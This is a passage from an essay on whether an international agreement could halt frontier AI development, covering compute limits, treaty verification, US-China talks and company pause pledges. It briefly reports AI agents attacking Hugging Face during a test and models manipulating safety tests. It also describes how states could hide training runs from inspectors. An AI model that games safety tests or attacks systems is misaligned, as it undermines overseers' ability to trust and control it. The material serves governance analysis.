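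Almost every country could break a ban on running AI as capable as today's open models, because the model files are already public and the hardware is cheap. A ban that starts now could at most stop more capable systems.

Far fewer countries could break a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. The United States and China already have the chips and the staff. The other countries together have about 3 million H100-equivalents, if their 18 per cent share applies to Stanford HAI's total. That would be enough for about ten such runs, but the chips are spread over dozens of countries, and American companies own many of them. A few rich governments might manage a run by seizing or buying what they need. A reasonable guess is that fewer than ten countries could break the ban today, and only two could do it easily.

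Compute will probably stay concentrated for some years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of the world's total, Europe 5 per cent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 per cent. But the share needed for the banned training run would shrink as software improved. If the compute required kept halving every 8 months for ten years, nine H100s could finish the run in 100 days, and the ban would have to stop private groups as well as governments. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much. If the ban halved the pace of progress, the run would take 1,600 chips, or about $40 million at today's prices, which nearly any government could afford. At a quarter of the old pace, it would take about 21,000 chips and half a billion dollars, which perhaps fifty countries could afford.

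The earlier calculation about willingness depends on how many countries are able to build advanced AI. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with two countries, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty. Governments influence each other's decisions, so the real increase could be smaller. Restricting chip sales and large experiments would keep the number of capable countries low for longer.

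## Could an international agreement hold if some country refused to join?

Probably fewer than ten countries could break a ban on the largest AI training runs today. The fourth premise of the one-country argument is that the other countries could not stop even one of these if it refused to join. Whether that is true depends on how soon the others would find out what it was doing, and on what they could then threaten or offer.

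### One provider or every country?

The economist Scott Barrett groups global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helps to provide them, by how many countries have to act. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives asteroid protection as an example of a good that needs only one provider. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the earth in 25 years, a single rich country could deflect it, and would have reason to do so even if nobody else paid. Eradicating smallpox required every country to act. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people nearby, smallpox would still exist. Cutting greenhouse gases requires many countries, but not all of them. As Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of Barrett's book on the subject, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to spoil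 everyone else's efforts.

When a single adopter could harm everyone, restraint needs every country to take part, as smallpox eradication did. If every country but one refuses to build an AI that might escape human control, and the last one builds it, the refusals have only delayed it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint and goods that need every country in separate chapters, and the comparison does fail for some technologies. One country that lets parents score their embryos does little harm to the rest, so a ban elsewhere can hold even if that country refuses to join.

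One strong country can sometimes enforce a ban against a holdout. The United States, for example, was largely responsible for stopping South Korea and Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons. The one-country argument gives less attention to this kind of enforcement than to the possibility that a single willing country can break a ban.

Calling a ban a public good also assumes that people want it. Barrett argues that worldwide bans on genetic enhancement and on cloning for medical research would be public goods. Anomaly objects that a public good should be something everyone can recognise as a benefit, whatever their morals, and that nobody knows how many people oppose these practices. A government that expects advanced AI to be safe could make the same objection to an AI treaty.

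### Would a government that understood the danger refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the disagreement would disappear if leaders understood the technology. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In the book's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they say that a government that believed this would gain nothing by racing to build superintelligence. It would want a treaty and help enforce it, because its own leaders would die too. Even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies.

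Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect holdouts are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They accept that some government might take that gamble, but say the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

They are probably right about how a government would behave if it shared their view, but getting governments to share it is difficult. North Korea's leaders know what nuclear weapons do because two of them destroyed cities in 1945, whereas nobody can safely demonstrate a superintelligence. Many experts also put the risk far below near-certainty. At a 10 per cent risk, racing was still the better choice in the simple payoff table given earlier.

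Their second argument requires convincing only a few powerful governments, instead of nearly two hundred. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said they would act in self-defence, a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't try to build it. But those governments would need to notice any such project in time to stop it.

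A simple calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose a government expects to gain E from a secret project if nobody stops it. The other countries have a chance d of discovering the project in time, and would then impose a loss of P. The project is a bad bet for that government when

P > E × (1 − d)/d

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty has to be nine times what the cheat hopes to gain to deter cheating, while at 50 per cent a penalty equal to the gain is enough. Longer projects are more likely to be discovered. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, a year-long project has a 72 per cent chance of being discovered, so the penalty needs to be only about two-fifths of the gain.

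*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact based on this kind of reasoning. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. These signs might include AI systems doing much more of the research on their own successors, or models trying more skilfully to manipulate safety tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

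Governments could sign such a pact while still disagreeing about how soon the danger will arrive, the question on which American and Chinese experts seem to differ most. A government that expects the warning signs to appear decades from now gives up little by signing. However, most of the signs would appear first inside a company's laboratory. A rival could more easily see a rise in computing from outside than a model's behaviour in a test, so the pact would still depend on inspectors.

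### How could members put pressure on a holdout?

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require enough of them to solve the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did none of these. The United States never joined. Canada joined and promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but by 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target, and it faced no serious penalty.

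Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state likely to be important in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was believable because Europe had an interest in carrying it out, and the United States never considered leaving the WTO because membership was worth so much.

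The best example of trade pressure on countries outside a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It barred members from trading these chemicals, or products that used them, with countries that had not signed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until staying out made little sense. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes existed, so joining cost little. Advanced AI has no close substitute, and a government that thought it could win the race to build it would need much stronger pressure to join. Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions may not be credible, and one likely reason is that the countries imposing them would lose trade too.

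Withholding chips could work faster than the Montreal Protocol did. Once the few countries that make advanced chips had joined, an outsider could lose nearly its whole foreign supply. Its existing chips would still work, but they would be outdated within a few years. Smuggling to China shows that export controls can leak, and *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that they also weaken American companies' incentive to invest. China is the biggest known buyer of smuggled chips, though, and as a member it would be helping to stop the smuggling.

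Together, the United States and China could put heavy pressure on almost any other country to join an agreement, but neither could easily force the other to join. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Trade is the obvious place to apply pressure, since China still needs foreign memory for its AI chips. The threat will weaken as China learns to make its own memory, and it would work only if China trusted the United States to lift the pressure after a deal. Many Chinese experts already suspect that the United States wants to keep China behind, and a threat that seemed to have that aim would confirm their suspicion.

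Members can also offer benefits to countries that join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer chips and access to data centres. This might persuade a country that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, but it would be less persuasive to one that wants military superiority. Anyone can already download good models, so the members would have to offer something better.

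Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments use military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Large data centres are easier targets than uranium plants inside mountains, but bombing one would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. No government could sensibly bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and both of the leading AI powers have them. Most countries that others could safely threaten with force depend on foreign chips, so cutting off their supply would probably stop them first.

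### A draft treaty for AI

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on computing. Both draw on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the 2025 paper explains much more fully how members would check each other.

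Their draft starts with a council of the United States and China, each of which could veto any decision. Other powerful countries could join later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ limit discussed earlier. They would cap further training of existing models at 10²³. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

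Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to declared sites. They would give a technical body a register of each chip's location and type, update it every 90 days, and announce transfers two weeks ahead. The council could also limit how many chips factories made each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave.

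The draft also restricts research, so that more efficient training methods do not undermine its limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for training. At that rate, a single H100 chip could, after two and a half years, do what now takes 16, the number that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Members would stop work on better general training methods and faster AI chips, but could continue research aimed at particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

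Countries outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up. That would gain some time, but less than the decades they want.

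A fixed limit would partly answer the complaint about permanent second place, since China could train up to the same limit as the United States. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, and they admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. An American government that saw the lead as vital to its security would find losing it hard to accept.

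### What could inspectors detect?

A chip register works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Inspectors could count new AI chips at a small number of factories and track them to declared sites. Existing chips are harder to count, and official records probably leave out many of those smuggled into China. Members would have to look for them using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informants.

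Inspectors who visit data centres can check whether the registered chips are there and running, but it is harder to tell what the chips are computing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables, which would let a company run its existing models but not train new ones. Chips that could reliably report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues think these need another two to five years of development.

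Before a monitored training run, inspectors would read the code and data to check that the company used only approved methods. They could later rerun some of the work to see whether the company had described it truthfully. These checks could catch a forbidden technique hidden inside a permitted run, but they would not reveal an undeclared run, so inspectors would still have to find the hidden chips.

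The table shows how long an undeclared cluster would take to break two limits. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumed chip speed, which is about two and a half times the speed used earlier for the run of 10²⁷ calculations, so the times are on the short side.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard to find? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Members may keep it unmonitored | 2 years | 2,000 years |
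| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

Inspectors have a good chance of enforcing the higher limit today. Anyone trying to exceed it within a year would need about 32,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips. The lower limit is much harder to enforce, because a cluster small enough for inspectors to miss easily could exceed it in four months.

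A small breach would not create a superintelligence, because a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would take less computing than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. The low limit leaves a margin in case training methods improve in secret, but that margin shrinks every year that research continues. The members mainly need to catch a cheat before its models get far beyond those that are already public.

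Inspectors would have the most trouble checking how people use finished models, because a model writing office software and a model designing its own successor can run on the same chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. That assumption looks weaker now. Wagman reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, partly because AI was speeding up AI research.

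Military sites are another weak point. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive facilities, because no army would let a rival's inspectors examine its computers freely. This gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do it, a difficulty Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. Members could reduce the problem by keeping AI chips out of most military buildings, but each government would have to trust the others' lists of exceptions.

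### Why might an agreement fail anyway?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for an AI treaty, and four countries have nuclear weapons despite it. The treaty could still succeed on its own terms, because a world with ten nuclear-armed countries is much less dangerous than one with fifty. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that allows no failures. By that standard, the nuclear treaty had failed by 1974, when India conducted its test.

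Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that the early nuclear treaty was weaker than the one they propose. The main exporters tightened controls on their sales only after India's nuclear test, whereas an AI treaty could restrict supplies from the start. The pair also don't ask for a permanent treaty, and say that eighty years might well be enough. This fairly answers the claim that a treaty would be useless, but it doesn't show that one would last eighty years.

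AI may also be harder to control than weapons were. Vaynman and Volpe argued that states struggle to limit technologies with both military and civilian uses, and AI has more civilian uses than any weapon. It also changes quickly, and private companies develop most of it. A trained model is easier to move across a border than a warhead. The proposed treaty avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the size of training runs for everyone, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a project is military. AI training also depends on fewer suppliers than most weapons do. But the limit would also deny hospitals and companies the benefits of larger models, so it would become less popular as those benefits became easier to see.

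People can accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and still think a pause is a bad strategy. Some expect that dishonest countries would continue in secret while honest ones stopped, and that more efficient training methods would help the dishonest ones most. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all the chips they had accumulated at once, leaving the world less time to react than if progress had been steady. Others would rather use advanced AI to help solve the safety problem, which a pause would delay.

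The proposed limits on research and chip production are meant to prevent such a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone should rely on AI to make its successors safe, because people would first need to trust the AI doing the work. A pause is therefore worthwhile if safety researchers gain more from the extra time than cheats do, which they probably would with strong verification. The objection would be much more persuasive if inspectors could see only the large declared sites.

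Bostrom raises the most worrying objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials, he argues, some people would have used it, whatever most people wanted. Surviving such a technology might require police able to watch almost everyone all the time, or a global authority able to stop any state. Bostrom warns that these powers could also create a lasting tyranny.

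Training frontier AI still takes buildings full of chips, which a few governments can watch without watching everyone's home. But if the cost of training keeps falling, people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They propose stopping the research that lowers the cost, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do.

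This would intrude on far fewer people than Bostrom's surveillance, but governments would still question researchers and ban some publications. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence they could control might gain unrivalled power. That reply is strong if superintelligence is likely soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away could reasonably refuse to give governments such powers now.

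### Where do the talks between governments stand?

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Serious talks did not resume until autumn 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Prescott, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026). Two days later Trump received Xi at the White House, where Xi called for AI to stay under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

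Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Prescott thought the channel might be no more than a promise that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls. After the meeting, Trump wrote that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intended to slow down.

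Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't agree on a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement on military decisions puts no limit on how capable the AI may be, and it would be hard to check, because a rival can't tell from outside whether an officer really considered a decision or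 just pressed a button.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement on human control of AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The proposal covers human oversight, reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it would not limit the size of the models that signatories could train.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on the size or ability of the AI models a country may train. The promises made so far resemble the United Nations climate convention that came before Kyoto. Barrett notes that almost every country joined that convention and every member complied, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions.

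## Can one country or company achieve anything by stopping first?

Until an agreement limits AI training, any country or company that holds back does so alone. The weak version of the one-country argument is that holding back alone cannot stop the technology, which is true of almost anything that several countries can build. But a country or company that stops first might still slow the others or persuade them to stop too. It might also make things worse by giving the lead to a less careful competitor.

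Most people who campaign for a pause want a joint one. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary argument in which one side keeps attacking a unilateral pause that the other never proposed. Alexander quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign, and Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to commit that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. Somebody still has to propose such a deal, and rivals may take the proposal more seriously if it comes from a country or company that has already given something up.

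### Why might a follower slow down?

A follower that has been copying the leader has less to copy once the leader stops. *America First*, a newsletter post written after the release of Kimi K3, points out that some people in the AI industry say both that Chinese companies advance by copying American models and that they would overtake America if it slowed down. If the first claim is true, an American pause might slow China too, with "no treaty required". The post calls this speculation and adds that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American laboratories now use.

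If the leader stops, how soon the follower catches up depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops completely, while the follower continues at a fraction f of its old pace. The follower catches up after L/f months. The average American lead is seven months, so catching up would take seven months if the follower doesn't slow at all, 14 months at half its old pace and 28 months at a quarter. Nobody has measured f. *America First* asks for a closely related figure, the share of each foreign release that comes from the public abilities of American models. The gap in compute between the two countries could explain China's steady lag without any copying, so f may not be far below 1.

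Copying also depends on what the leader releases, so a company that kept training in private but released nothing would give imitators no more to copy than one that stopped training. But this wouldn't make a dangerous model in its own laboratory any safer, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had really slowed down.

A follower may also slow down because it feels less hurried. A government that cuts corners only because it fears losing can take more care when its rival slows down. But a government that wants to win may see a chance to overtake, as the weaker country does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

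Finally, a rival may respond to a pause by stopping too. Governments tried to bring this about with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, with mixed results. In June 1963 Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and within two months three governments had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

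The successes had other causes too. The two sides had been negotiating about tests for years before 1963, and by 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart and had its own reasons to bring its warheads home. But Gorbachev's failed attempt shows that a country can stop, wait 18 months, and start again without disaster. The Americans could also tell that he had stopped, because seismographs detect large underground explosions. Soviet scientists had no such evidence after the United States gave up biological weapons. A pause in AI training would be more like the biological case unless the company let outsiders in to check.

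### Can Europe's rules spread?

A large market's rules can sometimes spread abroad without other countries agreeing to them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow European Union rules everywhere instead of making a separate product for Europe. It works best when the market is too valuable to leave, the regulator can enforce strict rules, customers can't easily move elsewhere, and separate versions cost more than they save. Other governments may also copy the law.

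The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer trained them, so a company can't avoid it by training its models outside the EU. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the law presumes that it carries a "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

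There is some evidence that the Act has influenced companies and governments outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties in 2025, and Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on high-impact uses and very large models. But companies were already writing safety policies. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and most such efforts are still voluntary. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the Act.

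Other companies have treated Europe as a separate market. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld an image-capable model from European customers, blaming unpredictable regulation. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check for Italian users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to get around internet blocks.

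Countries with looser rules can also influence a country that moves first. In November 2025, after complaints that the AI Act was hurting European companies, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. If fear of falling behind can weaken fairly mild rules, it would probably put much more pressure on a pause.

Even a strong Brussels effect would do little to stop the development of superintelligence. The EU's power comes from deciding what companies may sell in Europe, but a company could train a dangerous model and use it only in its own American laboratory. To influence that work, the EU would have to ban every product of any company that develops such models anywhere. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in a similar way, but this ban would take away AI that European hospitals and businesses use.

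### What could the first to stop lose?

Pausing first could make it harder for careful developers to stay careful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to take expensive safety measures, such as delaying a model when something looks wrong. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says the sponsorship did not affect the views in it. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a close rival makes the leader less careful, gives the argument some support. But the argument applies only if the leaders are more careful than the companies behind them and would use their lead to improve safety.

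Work could also move abroad. Data centres can't move quickly, but staff and money can, and a company can rent chips in another country. The clearest case of an AI company moving is Manus, a start-up founded in China, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The move made it easier to deal with American investors and had little to do with safety rules. When Meta then agreed to buy Manus, Chinese regulators opened an investigation, so the move hadn't taken Manus beyond their reach. Companies may also threaten to leave without doing so. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no such plans.

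A country that stops first may have less left to bargain with. In a paper on how the competition with China might look by 2028, Anthropic says that America's main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage". If China expects to catch up without giving anything in return, it has less reason to accept limits. But evenly matched countries may find it easier to pause, so a country might make a deal easier by giving up part of its lead, though it would have nothing left to bargain with if it gave up all of it.

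Many forms of restraint would slow AI development much less than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in a race that it began with ten times as much compute as China. This is one blogger's rough figure, but even if the true figure is several times higher, testing models and reporting accidents would not decide the race.

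### What did the companies promise in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

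Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for companies to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that outsiders could check the companies' promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which might need government help because some such agreements raise legal problems. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

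Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Sam Altman went furthest, promising in a post that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Wheatley (2026) reproduced the post in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their talk was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election trick.

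It was fair to dare the companies to stop first, but they had reasons to wait for each other. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin says they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. This belief is close to the one-country argument, and Martin thinks it explains why the companies talk about pacing progress rather than pausing it.

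Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown would suit the leader because it could preserve its lead. A delay that only the leader accepts is harder to explain as self-interest, so it is better evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will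 wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this wait could grow.

These steps are real but small. If a company finished four such models a year, the 14-day waits would total 56 days, about 15 per cent of the year, and its older models could continue the research during them. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over China. It is a larger share of Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, because Amodei says the top companies there are rarely more than a few months apart.

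The use of evaluators has advanced further than the slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. But according to Constantin, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed the leap in its latest Gemini model to AI improving itself. Amodei wants the law to limit this kind of progress.

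Amodei believes that rivals copy good behaviour. He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread evaluators or safety policies, which are a small burden compared with losing a lead. But Amodei runs the company that benefits from this story, and it is not evidence about whether a rival would copy a long delay in training. A six-week delay won't provide much evidence either, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival has slowed down deliberately or is running late.

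### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026 Alexander criticized people who do want companies to stop alone in his essay "Against SURA". SURA is his name for their strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies that worry about AI must stop even if they expect others to race on. Their worried employees must resign, including those who work on safety, and worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever China does. Alexander says the strategy includes "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

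Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He doubts that it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback called Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it, safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last possible moment before their competitors catch up. Alexander argues that if the safety-minded companies stop now, nobody will be able to do this.

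Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that there is a better kind of unilateral pause. A leading company would stop training frontier models, and perhaps also stop small experiments aimed at improving capabilities. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, and move its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others didn't follow, it would start training again. Irving and Alexander therefore want much the same thing to happen if nobody joins in, but they disagree about whether a company should pause to find out if others will.

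The payoff table from the discussion of races can show when such a trial is worthwhile. At a 15 per cent risk, each country gets −2 if both race and 3 if both stop. A country that stops while its rival races gets −3. Suppose the rival will race unless the other country stops first. Stopping for good is then worthwhile if the rival has more than a one in six chance of following. A country that stops for a tenth of the time and then gives up loses only about a tenth as much, so a 2 per cent chance is enough. The real loss could be larger, because a leader might not regain the customers, staff or technical lead it lost during the trial.

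Irving also questions whether companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than a simple one. A company that has promised to stop when its rivals do must decide from ambiguous evidence whether they have stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that stops without waiting for its rivals can put off this judgement, but it must later decide whether enough others have followed.

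Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome and that people should prepare for failing to get one. He disagrees about how much harm calls to stop would do. He thinks extreme calls could damage Plan C, but reasonable ones would probably help both plans. He also puts the burden of proof on the companies, since anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

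Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself, which he sees as saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and Plan C fails that test because a Chinese developer who thought the same way would race too. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. His first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one.

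Buterin gives a good reason not to recommend Plan C to everyone, but this doesn't show that a careful company already in the race would do better to leave. A more practical weakness of the plan is that companies must recognise the critical moment and stop just when they would lose most by stopping. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to hold back when safety requires it "capability restraint", and lists it with progress in safety research and good risk estimates as something safe development needs. A company that has never stopped can't be sure it is able to. A short pause now would give it some practice, even if no rival followed.

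### Amodei's condition

Amodei wrote in a September essay, quoted by Berkowitz, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. This assumes that f is 1 in the formula above and that China doesn't slow at all. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined that the US had a two-year lead and might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. The same share of today's seven-month lead would be less than two months.

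On 30 November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only if China did too. The two statements are consistent if he was objecting in November to a pause that left authoritarian states free to continue, which was the first reason he gave. But he also mentioned the great benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and both would count against a joint pause too.

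Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic than a pause, AsiaOne reports. He expects democracies to adopt controls on AI, including security measures and export restrictions that hold China back, and China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. His forecast about China is hard to reconcile with his warning in September. If the Party has its own reasons to slow down, China would not necessarily race ahead while America paused, and the United States could hold back for longer than its present lead.

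## If someone else will build it anyway, is it right to go ahead?

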